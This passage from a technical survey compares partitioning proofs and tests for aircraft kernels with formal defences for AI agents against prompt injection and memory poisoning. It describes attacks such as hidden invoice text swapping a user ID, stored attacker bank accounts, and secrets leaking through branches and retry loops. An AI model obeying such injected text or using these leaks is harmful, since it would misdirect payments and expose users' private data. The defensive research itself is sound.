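User thread 2 gets only 16 of its 20 units because, after time 20, the main thread is entitled to 24 units and user thread 2 to 20, but only 40 remain. The kernel has in effect given the main thread time that user thread 1 had already used.

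Tests of Level A software must meet a demanding measure called modified condition/decision coverage, which requires showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Tests can meet this requirement without ever having a thread delete itself at the wrong moment. Cofer and Rangarajan say such measures can be ineffective at revealing errors that involve timing or the order of events.

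The NASA team translated the code almost line by line into the language of SPIN, a model checker. They first had SPIN check the values of variables, but this did not find the error. They then wrote a rule about the idle thread, which the kernel runs when no other thread has work. Because the budgets left some time spare, this thread should run at least once in every 60-unit period. In the faulty sequence it never ran, and SPIN reported the violation. The rule is necessary but not sufficient for time partitioning, so a kernel could pass this check and still have other timing errors.

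The hardest part was modelling everything around the kernel, especially the clock and timer. If the model let clock and timer signals arrive in any order, SPIN reported failures that could never happen on a real computer. The first model of the kernel's surroundings took two person-months. The team later built another in one person-week by starting with a very permissive model and adding a restriction whenever SPIN reported an impossible sequence.

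SPIN also had too many states to explore, and one search used up four gigabytes of memory without finishing. The team first restricted a thread's running time before an event to none of its available time, all of it, or half of the time left in the period. This made the search smaller, and any timing error that SPIN found would still be real, but SPIN could miss errors that occurred only with other running times.

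Even then, SPIN could not search every state. The team traced part of the problem to a counter that increased by one every period. Each thread kept a copy of the counter from the last time it ran, and the kernel decided whether to give the thread a new budget by checking only whether the two values were equal. SPIN still treated period 1,000 and period 1,001 as different states, even if everything else was the same.

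Honeywell's developers confirmed that in this version every thread ran in every period, so a thread's copy of the counter could never be more than one behind. The team could therefore use a counter that alternated between 0 and 1. In the full system, a thread might wait several periods, and an alternating counter could return to its old value and wrongly appear unchanged. For that case, the team replaced the counter and its copy with a true-or-false record of whether they were equal.

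With these changes, SPIN could search all the states of both the faulty and the corrected model. One complete search of the corrected model took about three seconds and 13 megabytes of memory, and found no violation of the rule about the idle thread.

The team had the benefit of hindsight in this experiment, since it knew that the code contained an error. A later case was closer to normal development. Within a day, a Honeywell developer with no experience of SPIN extended the model to include code for sharing unused time, and the first search found an error. Honeywell had discovered the same error a week earlier, but had needed three days to work out its cause. With SPIN, the developer could replay the steps that produced it.

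Penix and colleagues also noticed that developers tended to reuse their test setups to model the kernel's environment. A test setup usually supplies a fixed series of events, so reusing one loses much of the advantage of model checking.

### Why certification still relies on tests

The proofs differ in how much of the real system they cover, and all of them need the hardware to behave in certain ways.

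| Work | Subject of the proof or search | Is timing included? | What the hardware must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Vito | Three simplified designs | No | Enforce the access rules |
| SRI International, on Schultz | Model of the processor, management unit and kernel instructions | Yes | Match the model, including its timing |
| Greve and colleagues, on the AAMP7 | Hand-written model of microcode | No | Execute the microcode as modelled |
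| Murray and colleagues, on seL4 | C source code | No | Match the model, with no direct memory access by devices |
| Penix and colleagues, on DEOS | Translated part of the C++ source code | Processor budgets only | Deliver clock and timer signals as modelled |

EASA's definition of robust partitioning includes hardware failures and hardware design errors, but these proofs assume that neither occurs. If radiation changes an entry in a memory table, the computer no longer matches the model, and the theorem no longer applies. Applicants therefore also need evidence about the hardware, such as fault tests and an analysis of how it can fail.

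Security certification has made more use of proofs. The highest levels of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating secure products, require a formal statement of the security policy and a proof that the high-level design satisfies it. Even these levels do not require a proof of the code itself, according to Murray and colleagues.

Developers of civil aircraft software have traditionally verified it with reviews and tests. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants use formal methods to meet some objectives in place of other reviews, analyses or tests. They still have to run tests on the target computer. These tests can reveal problems that a model leaves out, such as a compiler error or a misunderstanding about the processor.

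Another obstacle is that an aircraft supplier that already has to test its kernel may see little reason to spend years on a proof that replaces only some of those tests. Later changes to the kernel can also make the proof out of date. seL4's proof applies directly to the C code, so a computer can check whether it still holds after a change. If a proof is about a hand-written model instead, someone has to update the model and compare it with the code again.

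A proof is more worthwhile when a supplier expects to use one kernel with many combinations of applications, including applications not yet written. A noninterference proof covers every combination whose configuration satisfies the proof's assumptions, and checking those assumptions takes less work than testing every combination.

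## Proofs that agent software keeps untrusted or private data apart

The seL4 proof holds no matter what programs outside the kernel do. Researchers have begun to prove similar theorems about agents, treating the harness like the kernel and the language model like an application. The theorems cover what the harness does with the model's output. Most of them hold for any output, so they don't require proof that the model will ignore a hidden command.

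### Labels on data

Most of this work uses information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s in which software labels every value and updates the labels as it processes the data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the simplest scheme, in which one label marks a value as trusted or untrusted and another marks it as public or secret. A value computed from several others gets the strictest label of each kind. If the office assistant merges a trusted, secret salary list with an untrusted, public web page, the result is untrusted and secret.

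Each tool has a policy listing the labels it accepts. A payment tool might accept only trusted account numbers, and a tool that emails outsiders might accept only public text. The harness blocks any call that has an input with the wrong label, whatever the model wrote to justify it.

A label can also list the people who may read a value, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). When two values are combined, only people on both lists may read the result. If finance and management may read a budget, and personnel and management may read a salary list, only management may read a summary of both.

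Labels have to track decisions as well as data. If a program sends an email only when an account balance is above a threshold, the recipient learns something about the balance even if the email doesn't mention it. The software therefore keeps a label for the program's current position and marks it secret inside any branch that depends on secret data.

Any part of a language model's output may depend on any part of its context, so the harness has to give the output the combined label of everything in the context. After an agent reads one web page, everything it writes is labeled untrusted, and the payment tool will reject it even if the page had nothing to do with payments.

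### One model to plan and another to read

In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. One plans the task and requests tool calls but never reads untrusted text. The other reads untrusted text but cannot call tools, and returns only values such as an amount or a date. The planner can pass these values to tools by name without seeing them.

CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, combine this split with labels. In CaMeL, the planner turns the user's request into a program. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records against a separate policy for each tool. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) points out that CaMeL's protection depends on someone writing every policy correctly.

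If a user asks CaMeL to pay an invoice, a hidden command in the invoice cannot add a step to CaMeL's program, but it can change a value the program uses. Ji, Wu and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated smart home in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026). The owner asked CaMeL to let a daughter in, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL planned the right steps, but text an attacker had added to the message replaced her ID with the attacker's. A policy that accepted only IDs typed by the owner would have blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked the owner's legitimate request.

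FIDES, from Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the planner chooses each step after the previous one has run. It hides a tool result in a named variable only if showing it to the planner would restrict later tool calls. When the planner needs information about hidden data, it can query the reading model, whose answer must fit a fixed format such as yes or no.

Costa and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for FIDES that covers trust. Their guarantee for secrets is weaker, because it covers copies of a secret but not decisions based on it. Garby, Gordon and Sands note in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026) that the theorem applies to only one fixed agent loop. CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and its designers left one to future work.

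FIDES and CaMeL both make some tasks harder or impossible. Researchers usually measure this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, travel and banking tasks with commands planted in the tool results. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every planted command, but hiding data was not enough by itself, because some attacks worked without policy checks. With the checks off, hiding data reduced completed tasks by 6.3 percent. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more when both used o1. CaMeL's checks reduced task completion more in a later test by Garby and colleagues, from 32 to 18 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2.

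### A leak through a branch not taken

Garby and colleagues also found two ways for a secret to escape CaMeL's labels. One arises because CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program actually changes the variable. Suppose a program uses a secret account balance and two yes-or-no variables, A and B.

| Step | If the balance is above the threshold | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Set A and B to yes | Both are public | Both are public |
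| If the balance is above the threshold, set A to no | A is no, and secret | Skipped: A is yes, and public |
| If A is yes, set B to no | Skipped: B is yes, and public | B is no, and public |
| If B is yes, send an email | The email goes out | No email |

In both cases, B ends up with a public label, even though its value reveals whether the balance is above the threshold. In the middle column, CaMeL skips the step that would have changed B, so it never raises B's label. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s.

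A standard solution is to stop a program that tries to change something public inside a branch that depends on a secret. The program in the middle column would then stop at its second step. An observer could still learn one bit by seeing that it stopped, and most information-flow systems allow this leak.

The other leak makes that single bit more serious. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure, and CaMeL does not track labels in this loop. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal another bit, and enough attempts could reveal the entire secret. CaMeL's designers knew that the loop passed information between attempts, so they censored the error messages to limit this, but they had no proof that this was enough. A theorem about the interpreter alone would not have covered the loop.

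### Forked conversations and a theorem about probabilities

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents, so that one theorem would cover the entire agent, including its retry loop. Every value in LLMbda has a label, and so does the conversation with the model.

A program can fork the conversation, which means working in a temporary copy and then discarding it, and it can also clear a conversation. To classify an outsider's email, for example, a program can fork the conversation, clear the copy, show the model the email there and keep only the answer. The answer is untrusted, but the original conversation remains trusted because it never contained the email. Programmers can therefore separate planning from reading wherever they need to, instead of accepting one fixed design.

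The central theorem is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. It compares two runs of a program that differ only in data an observer is not allowed to see. Because a model's answers vary, the theorem compares the probabilities of the results the observer can see. If the program always finishes, each such result must be equally likely in both runs. "Termination-insensitive" means that a secret may still affect whether the program finishes, including whether a policy check stops it.

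Suppose that with one secret, a program answers yes in 50 percent of runs, answers no in 30 percent, and doesn't finish in 20 percent. With another secret, it answers yes in 40 percent and no in 40 percent. The theorem allows this difference because the unfinished runs could account for it. Both sets of results fit within 50 percent yes and 40 percent no, which add up to less than 100. The theorem rules out 20 percent yes and 60 percent no for the second secret, because 50 and 60 add up to more than 100. In general, the gap between the two sets of probabilities cannot exceed the average share of runs that don't finish.

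To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues defined an imaginary version of each run that skips any computation as soon as its label becomes one the observer may not see. This resembles deleting one partition's instructions in the classical definition of noninterference. The imaginary version is identical for both secrets and produces each visible result at least as often as either real run, so it provides the common upper limit the theorem requires.

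The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It covers the interpreter that runs the agents, not a hand-written model like the one used for the AAMP7. The proof allows the language model to answer with any text, including code that the interpreter then runs, but it assumes that the probability of each answer depends only on the conversation the model receives.

The theorem holds for any consistent system of labels, so the labels could also name departments. A policy on the invoice tool could then keep out any discount derived from the salesperson's note.

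### An explicit override

Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted data. LLMbda's *endorse* instruction relabels an untrusted value as trusted. If a program sorts emails into eight fixed categories and endorses the result, an email's author can choose among eight values (three bits) but cannot insert any other text. FIDES has an optional exception for such small sets of values. In LLMbda, each exception is an instruction in the program, so a reviewer can find it. A second theorem shows that endorsing data cannot release secrets, whatever the attacker writes.

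Garby and colleagues used LLMbda to build an agent called Randori. Its planner writes a program and practises in a simulated world before running the program in the real one. Error messages in the simulation contain no outside data. This practice replaces CaMeL's unprotected retry loop. The researchers ran each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times without attacks, for a total of 48 runs per model.

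| Agent | Completed with GPT-5.2 | Completed with Qwen3.7-plus | Completed with MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| Randori without *endorse* | Not tested | 30 | 26 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 | Not tested | 34 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 | Not tested | 18 |

They then combined each task with nine attacks, again three times per model, and Randori resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs. In about two-thirds of the runs, the attack needed a tool call that the planner would never have included, so planning before reading was enough to stop it. The other 423 runs were a harder test. Both failures occurred in a task that told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the program had endorsed them, as the task required.

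The proof does not explain why Randori completed more tasks than CaMeL with its checks on. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and lets its planner endorse data. The margins of error are around 20 percentage points because there were so few tasks. Garby and colleagues also wrote the simulated bank's tools in LLMbda, whereas a real agent would use outside tools that the proof does not cover.

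### Labels that accumulate until an agent can do nothing

Without overrides, the label on an agent's context can only become stricter. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with finite sets of readers and trust levels, the maximum number of times the label can change is the number of readers plus the number of trust levels, minus one. With three departments as the readers and two trust levels, the label can change at most four times.

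| What the assistant reads | Who may receive its output | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Sales, finance, personnel | Trusted |
| A price list for sales and finance | Sales, finance | Trusted |
| A web page | Sales, finance | Untrusted |
| A budget for finance only | Finance | Untrusted |
| A salary list for personnel only | Nobody | Untrusted |

Reading more data cannot loosen the label. APPA therefore gives the agent several ways to continue after a refusal. An approving authority, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, can permit one exact tool call. A trusted program can remove the sensitive parts of a text. The agent can also read the text in a temporary branch, which starts with the main context's label and can return only values in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity level.

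A misled model in the branch could still return a false severity level that fits the format. Whoever deploys APPA must decide whether to treat such values as trusted. Kravchenko and colleagues describe their guarantee as authorised and audited release, "not general noninterference", because an authority may deliberately let information through.

In 1,320 test runs with APPA's checks on, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed 64.2 to 91 percent of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. Agents completed far more tasks when they had ways to recover from a refusal. With one model on a set of corporate tasks, the agent completed 88 percent with the full version of APPA, 56.5 percent without branches, and 35 percent without suggested remedies. No attack succeeded when these features were removed.

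### Data that stays in memory

A memory store can bring an attack into a later request. In an example from Girrens and Wang, on Monday an agent saves the details of an invoice, including an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday".

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, stores each result with its label. On Tuesday the planner receives only a description, such as "details of the Acme invoice", and writes a complete plan without reading the contents. Before any tool runs, a checker works through the plan, including both sides of every branch. It rejects the plan because the payment would use an untrusted account number. SPA then ends the request instead of requesting another plan, so repeated attempts cannot leak information through refusals. SPA checks each plan against fixed rules, but Girrens and Wang do not prove a general noninterference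 theorem about it.

The checks also rejected many legitimate plans. On AgentDojo, they reduced completed tasks from 53.0 to 29.0 percent and successful attacks from 0.4 percent to zero. The 0.4 percent rate shows that planning before reading had already stopped nearly all the attacks. On a version whose tasks each span several requests, completed tasks fell from 62.5 to 35.3 percent, and attacks recorded as successful fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack was a weak test of commands that stay in memory and take effect later.

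*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) requires approval instead of rejecting the plan. The main model receives only a reference to untrusted memory, never the contents. To pay the invoice, the model submits a payment request containing that reference, and PerMIT shows the approver the exact account number, its source and the user's original instruction. The approver can be the user, a language model or both.

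Jiang and colleagues prove two properties, and checked the proofs for a single user in Lean:

- **Action integrity:** every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or that the approver accepted for that tool.
- **Reasoning integrity:** if two runs have the same typed input, the same random choices and the same display and decisions, the agent behaves identically in both, however much the hidden contents of memory differ.

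The agent can follow any strategy, so the theorems do not depend on how well the model resists manipulation.

An approval in PerMIT covers a value and a tool but not the rest of the call. After someone approves an account number for one payment, the agent can reuse that number in another payment with a different amount. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a single-use approval that includes the amount. In Louck's design, two independent trusted sources can also confirm a value, and an agent's summary of an untrusted page stays untrusted even if its wording looks harmless. Louck used a model checker to check all 3,270 reachable states of a small version with three memory slots and up to two sessions, and argued by hand that the result holds for larger versions.

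PerMIT also has a shared mode, in which an entry becomes available to everyone without further approval once enough users have confirmed it. The guarantee in this mode is statistical and depends on how often the people or models confirming entries make mistakes.

### Disclosure that the user wants

Noninterference can forbid things users want an agent to do. If Alice tells her assistant to send her availability to anyone who requests a meeting, a stranger's email will affect what the assistant discloses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and harness but never obeys untrusted text. An agent is secure in this sense if it has no leak that the imaginary agent lacks. This definition allows a hidden command to send Alice's availability, because the stranger could have obtained the same information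 by asking for a meeting, but it rules out a command that makes the agent send a password-reset code.

Dongol applied this definition to 25 small agents and proved in Isabelle whether each was secure. In one agent, Alice approves the use of the email tool before each reply. A hidden command can use her approval to send private data, and the harness then blocks Alice's reply because the approval is used up. If she instead approves the exact text of the reply, the command can send only that text.

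Even the safer version can leak information through timing. If the private data is identical to Alice's approved reply, the hidden command sends that reply one step earlier than planned. An attacker who can time messages then learns that the two match.

A harness that refuses every call satisfies this definition, just as a computer that never runs its partitions satisfies the Collins engineers' theorem. Dongol's general theorems also allow the model to do less than LLMbda's do. They require that the plan be fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, and that the timing of the model's disobedience not depend on a secret or on the harness's responses.

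### Separate state for each user

Most of these systems try to stop outsiders from misleading an agent or obtaining its secrets. SEAgent, designed by Ji and colleagues, also aims to isolate the users of one agent from each other. It gives each user a separate context, memory, set of tool results and record of information flows. Ji and colleagues argue that a user's tool calls and results depend only on that user's context and memory, so nothing another user does can affect them.

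This argument takes up less than a page, and Ji and colleagues did not check it by computer. Its weak point is the claim about tool results. They assume that the tools are trustworthy, but users can still affect each other through a trustworthy tool. If sales and finance use the same spreadsheet, a change by sales alters what the spreadsheet tool returns to finance, even though their contexts and memories are separate. The conclusion therefore holds only if the tools, files and databases behind the agent also keep users apart.

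### What has to be trusted

Each of these systems moves the burden from the model to something else.

| System | Scope of the guarantee | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | No theorem | Tool policies, the interpreter and the loop around it |
| FIDES | One agent loop | User messages, tool descriptions, labels and policies |
| LLMbda | Every program in the language | Labels on data sources, checks inside tools and each override |
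| PerMIT | The memory of one user | Typed input, the display and the approver's decisions |
| SPA | Each plan that passes the checker | The user's request, labels, policies and the link from each tool name to a program |
| APPA | Each tool call | Declarations of what tools do, programs that clean data and approving authorities |
| SEAgent | Each user's context and memory | Tools that keep users apart |

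Labels and policies serve the same purpose as an aircraft's configuration tables, and a proof cannot detect a wrong entry in either. Ji and colleagues had a language model label 80 tools and compared its labels with those of human reviewers. Agreement was 0.95 overall, where 1 is perfect, but 0.77 for tool sensitivity. The model rated a web browser tool as low in sensitivity, while the reviewers rated it as moderate because of phishing. Ji and colleagues therefore recommend that people check the labels.

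Approvers can make mistakes too. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests for confirmation can tire people, and that attackers may manipulate them. A language model doesn't get tired, but with one as the approver, the guarantee again depends on a model's judgement.

The proofs also assume that the computers running the model work correctly. LLMbda's theorem would not apply if the model server mixed up two users' requests, because an answer would depend on more than one conversation. Kernel proofs make similar assumptions about the processor, but aircraft engineers can test the exact processor that will fly. A company that rents a model usually can't inspect the provider's servers. None of these theorems limits how long one user's requests can delay another's, so none is a counterpart to time partitioning.

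## Tests that try to break a partition

Engineers test partitioning on the real computer whether or not a proof exists. They either compare an application's behaviour with and without the other applications running, or run it alongside one written to misbehave.

### Empty partitions, then full ones

The FAA's handbook on integrating real-time operating systems splits the comparison between two stages of building an IMA system. The application supplier first runs its program alone on the platform, with the same memory and time windows it will have once the other applications are installed. The integrator then adds those applications one at a time or in related groups, which makes problems easier to trace.

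Before comparing the results, the integrator has to confirm that the program's settings are the same in both stages, since moving the program's time window can be enough to slow its responses. How serious a difference is depends on its cause. A small breach of an operating system rule may be easy to correct, but a scheduling error in an operating system that regulators have already accepted could cause the system to lose that acceptance.

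Engineers also have to decide which differences count as failures. CAST-2's strict protection rules out any effect from a neighbour, while its safe protection, which Rushby also lists in *Partitioning and Protection*, rules out only effects on safety. Displays that refresh two microseconds late whenever the maintenance log is running are not strictly protected, but they may still be safely protected if they meet every deadline.

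### A neighbour that misbehaves

Running an application beside healthy neighbours reveals little about what happens when one of them fails, so testers also load a program written to cause trouble. The table shows how they might do this with the log on the imaginary computer.

| What the faulty log does | What should happen to the log | What the neighbours should show |
|---|---|---|
| Writes just past each end of its memory | The health monitor reports a memory violation and restarts it | Unchanged data |
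| Keeps running at the end of its window | The kernel stops it and later reports a missed deadline | Windows that start on time |
| Sends messages as fast as it can | Its queue fills up and it gets an error | Messages on other ports that arrive as usual |
| Calls the kernel with impossible values | It gets an error code | No change |
| Keeps asking the kernel to create new objects | The kernel refuses once it reaches its quota | Requests that still succeed |

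The FAA published a sample plan for such tests in 2002. In one test, a task requests memory in an endless loop while a critical task occasionally requests a small amount. In another, a task keeps starting new tasks, and testers check whether this changes the timing of a critical task. The plan also includes overflowing a program's stack, the memory that holds data for its unfinished function calls.

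Testers can also inject random faults, which may expose problems they would not have thought of. In *Experiences from Verifying a Partitioning Kernel Using Fault Injection*, Barbosa and Karlsson (2009) added memory protection to µC/OS-II, a small real-time kernel, and ran two programs on it. Their tool flipped one random bit in the registers of the low-priority program. They counted a violation if the kernel crashed or the high-priority program's output differed from its output in a fault-free run.

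In 217 of the 284 experiments, the program never reached the instruction where the tool was due to flip a bit. In the other 67, three flips broke the partitioning. One of them changed the low-priority program's stack pointer, the register that holds the address of its stack. When the kernel next switched programs, it tried to save the registers at the wrong address and crashed. µC/OS-II originally had no partitions, and it used every program's stack pointer without checking it. Barbosa and Karlsson made the kernel check the address first. They then ran a program that corrupted its own stack pointer, and the kernel did not crash.

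The other two flips made the low-priority program write into a library that both programs used. A configuration error had given every program write access to the library's memory, although they only needed to read and execute it. The experiments recorded the high-priority program's output but not its timing, so they provide little evidence about time partitioning.

### The FAA's case study

*Commercial Off-The-Shelf Real-Time Operating System and Architectural Considerations* (Krodel, 2004) describes how one aircraft equipment developer used the FAA's 2002 plan. The developer had extensively modified a commercial operating system to run several partitions on one processor. It ran the stress tests and found no anomalies. It had already written many of the same protections into the system's requirements, so its ordinary tests covered them. Some of the plan's tests did not apply, because the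 developer had removed the feature that let programs request memory while running.

Preparing the tests was more useful than running them. While analysing the memory layout, the engineers discovered an obscure way for a stack to overflow. They rearranged the memory so that a stack growing past the end of its page would trigger an exception, which the operating system could handle. The study also raised the concern that the PowerPC processor's memory-protection registers had no parity check, a simple way to detect a changed bit, so radiation might alter them undetected.

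Krodel concluded that stress tests should cover the whole system, including its applications, message queues and monitoring, because the operating system depends closely on the hardware. The study covers only one system, and its developers had been careful about partitioning from the start. Krodel thought the plan might be more useful for an operating system whose developers had not followed DO-178B.

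### Nine problems in XtratuM

XtratuM is a hypervisor (a kernel that can run a separate operating system in each partition) for spacecraft and other critical systems. In *Separation Kernel Robustness Testing*, Grixti, Sammut and colleagues tested its hypercalls, the calls partitions use to request services from it. For each data type, they chose values likely to cause trouble, such as zero and the largest and smallest possible numbers. A tool then generated a test for every combination of values. For instance, the hypercall that resets a partition takes three numbers. Eight test values for one and five for each of the others give 200 tests.

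Some of the values were deliberately valid, because if a call's first value is invalid, the kernel may reject the call before it reaches a mistake in how it handles the second.

Grixti and colleagues ran 2,662 tests on 39 of the XtratuM hypervisor's 61 hypercalls and found nine problems that its developers had missed. The tests ran on a simulated computer with the software of EagleEye, a reference satellite mission that the European Space Agency uses to try out new technology.

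| Hypercall | Input | Result | Problems | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the system | An invalid mode | The system reset | 3 | Return an error |
| Set a timer | An interval of one microsecond | The kernel halted or the simulator crashed | 2 | Reject intervals under 50 microseconds |
| Set a timer | A negative interval | The kernel reported success | 1 | Return an error |
| Run a batch of hypercalls | Invalid addresses | The kernel tried to run the batch, causing memory errors | 3 | Temporarily remove the hypercall |

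Only partitions with special privileges can reset the system, but any partition can set a timer. When the interval was one microsecond, the timer had always expired again by the time the kernel checked it, so the kernel's timer routine kept calling itself until the stack overflowed. A partition that set such a short interval by mistake could therefore stop all five partitions.

The batch call could also break time partitioning. A partition could pack many slow hypercalls into one batch, and the kernel might still be executing them when it should have switched to the next partition.

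All nine problems came from 83 of the tests. The other 2,579, including 991 on memory management, found none. But the researchers did not check every return code against the manual, so they may have missed cases where the kernel returned the wrong one. They also left out the ten hypercalls that take no parameters, and did not systematically vary the system's state before each call. *A robustness testing campaign for IMA-SP partitioning kernels* (2015) appears to describe the same campaign, so it should not count as separate evidence.

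Few detailed results of this kind are public. According to ESA's *IMA-SP Kernel Qualification Preparation* (2016), the suppliers of the XtratuM, PikeOS and AIR kernels assessed their own products and shared the results under confidentiality agreements. ESA could partly cross-check XtratuM because its code was open, but could not check closed-source products. ESA's *IMA Separation Kernel Qualification Campaign* describes a 36-month project with a €500,000 budget to upgrade XtratuM and qualify it with a dedicated set of tests.

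### A proposal to test every mechanism

Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone (2022), in *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors*, argue that existing methods each test only part of a hypervisor, and that standards give evaluators little precise guidance on what to test. Their proposed framework covers eight mechanisms that Blasum had identified:

- **Memory and devices:** access control for applications' memory, for the kernel's memory and for devices, along with fixed memory quotas.
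- **Time and processor state:** clearing registers between partitions, a fixed schedule, upper limits on execution time, and padding that makes each use of a resource take equally long.

In the framework, test partitions attack the hypervisor while ordinary partitions run a realistic workload. A monitor checks whether the ordinary partitions still work and whether their data remains intact and private. The framework also links each test to a certification requirement, so evaluators can see which requirements the tests cover. Cesarano and colleagues did not try the framework on any platform, so it does not yet show how well any particular hypervisor isolates its partitions.

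In *Timing Covert Channel Analysis of the VxWorks MILS Embedded Hypervisor* (2021), Cotroneo, De Simone and Natella worked with a licensed security laboratory and showed that a malicious program on this commercial hypervisor could use timing to send information out of its partition. Tests that only look for forbidden writes to memory would miss such a leak.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose each test run has the same probability *p* of revealing a violation, and the runs are independent. The probability that *n* runs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, testers can set this probability to 5 percent:

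(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* runs without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 1,296 such runs, the limit is 0.23 percent. Randori, the agent built with LLMbda, had two failures in 1,296 runs, which raises the limit to about 0.49 percent. That figure is optimistic for new tasks, because the runs repeated the same 144 combinations of task and attack and so were not fully independent.

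Showing that an aircraft system fails no more than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342,000 years on one computer. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. If a system only barely met that requirement, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure, and they can rarely afford more than ten copies.

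Running the tests faster helps only if the system normally receives inputs slowly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing a single copy takes about 16 months instead of 1.14 million years. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs every second, so faster testing would save little time.

Testers could also fix each error as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 errors to meet the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

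Designers could also run several separately written versions of a program and compare their outputs, but the versions may share mistakes. In an experiment with 27 versions of one program, versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing can measure low or moderate reliability, but not the reliability that life-critical systems need.

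### Why analysis has to come first

The 3/*n* limit applies only to inputs chosen in the same way as those in the test. XtratuM's timer interval is a 64-bit number, so even if every positive interval under 50 microseconds had halted the kernel, a tester choosing intervals at random would have hit one only about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts. A billion random tests would almost certainly have missed the fault, but a programmer who entered an interval in the wrong unit might have triggered it the first time the program ran. Grixti and colleagues found it because 1 is an obvious value to try.

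Engineers therefore choose tests from the partitioning analysis. In its handbook, the FAA tells them to consider every kind of shared memory, including caches, queues and registers, as well as interrupts, scheduling and hardware failures. They also trace which applications depend on each resource. The resulting list would have included the library in Barbosa and Karlsson's experiment. A tester who tried to write to each of the library's pages would have found the configuration error without waiting for a bit flip to expose it by chance. One blocked write is good evidence about the rest of a page because the MMU applies the same permissions to the whole page.

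This approach works best when the interface is small and fixed. XtratuM has 61 hypercalls, and the type of every value is known, so testers can say exactly which calls they have covered. They can also divide the values into groups that the kernel should treat alike, and test the edges of each group. The FAA's 2002 study warns that this is a poor way to test combinations of inputs, which cause most of the hard-to-find faults. The DEOS error, for example, appeared only when a thread deleted itself at the wrong moment.

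An agent's harness can also limit tool calls to a fixed list, with a known format for each value, but the text that the model reads has no comparable list. Two sentences with the same meaning may affect the model differently, so testing one gives weaker evidence about the other than a blocked write to a memory page gives about writes to the rest of that page.

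## Experiments that run an agent with and without another's data

The two-run comparison that engineers use on aircraft computers also works for an agent. Testers can give the office assistant the same request from finance twice, once with only finance's records in the memory store and once with a salesperson's note added, and compare the results.

The results are harder to interpret than on an aircraft. An agent may answer the same request differently even when nothing around it has changed, and people share a memory store partly so that it will change some answers.

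### Harmless habits that spoil another user's answer

Yang, Li and colleagues (*No Attacker Needed*, 2026) looked for errors that arise when nobody intends harm. One user makes a reasonable request that includes a personal convention, the agent stores it, and a different user later asks a related question.

One of their examples involves the phrase "last year" in a hospital database. Suppose today is 1 June, and the hospital admitted no patients in the previous calendar year but two this February.

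| User | Request | Period the agent uses | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Count patients last year | Previous calendar year | 0, correct |
| B | Count patients last year (past 12 months) | Past 12 months | 2, correct |
| C | Count patients last year | Past 12 months | 2, wrong |

User C asks the same question as user A, but the agent has since stored user B's definition. The answer looks plausible, and user C cannot tell where the definition came from.

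Yang and colleagues tested two systems, both running GPT-4o. The first, EHRAgent, answers questions about patient records by writing database code. They ran it on two collections of hospital records, MIMIC-III and eICU. EHRAgent stores each question with its code and shows the model similar entries when it answers later questions. The second system, MURMUR, simulates an assistant in a Slack workspace, where every user's conversations stay in one shared context.

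The researchers wrote 34 conventions, paired each with up to three later tasks, and ran each pair three times. They chose only tasks that the agent had completed successfully without the convention. Some conventions changed the meaning of a term, as in the "last year" example. Others changed how the agent processed a result (for example, rounding a cost to the nearest dollar) or the procedure it followed (for example, counting each patient only once).

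They also tested cleaning records before storage. A separate model call rewrote each record to remove anything specific to one user, or stored nothing if it couldn't do this safely. The table gives the share of runs that the convention affected, with and without this step.

| What the convention changed | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a term | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
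| Processing of a result | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Procedure | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
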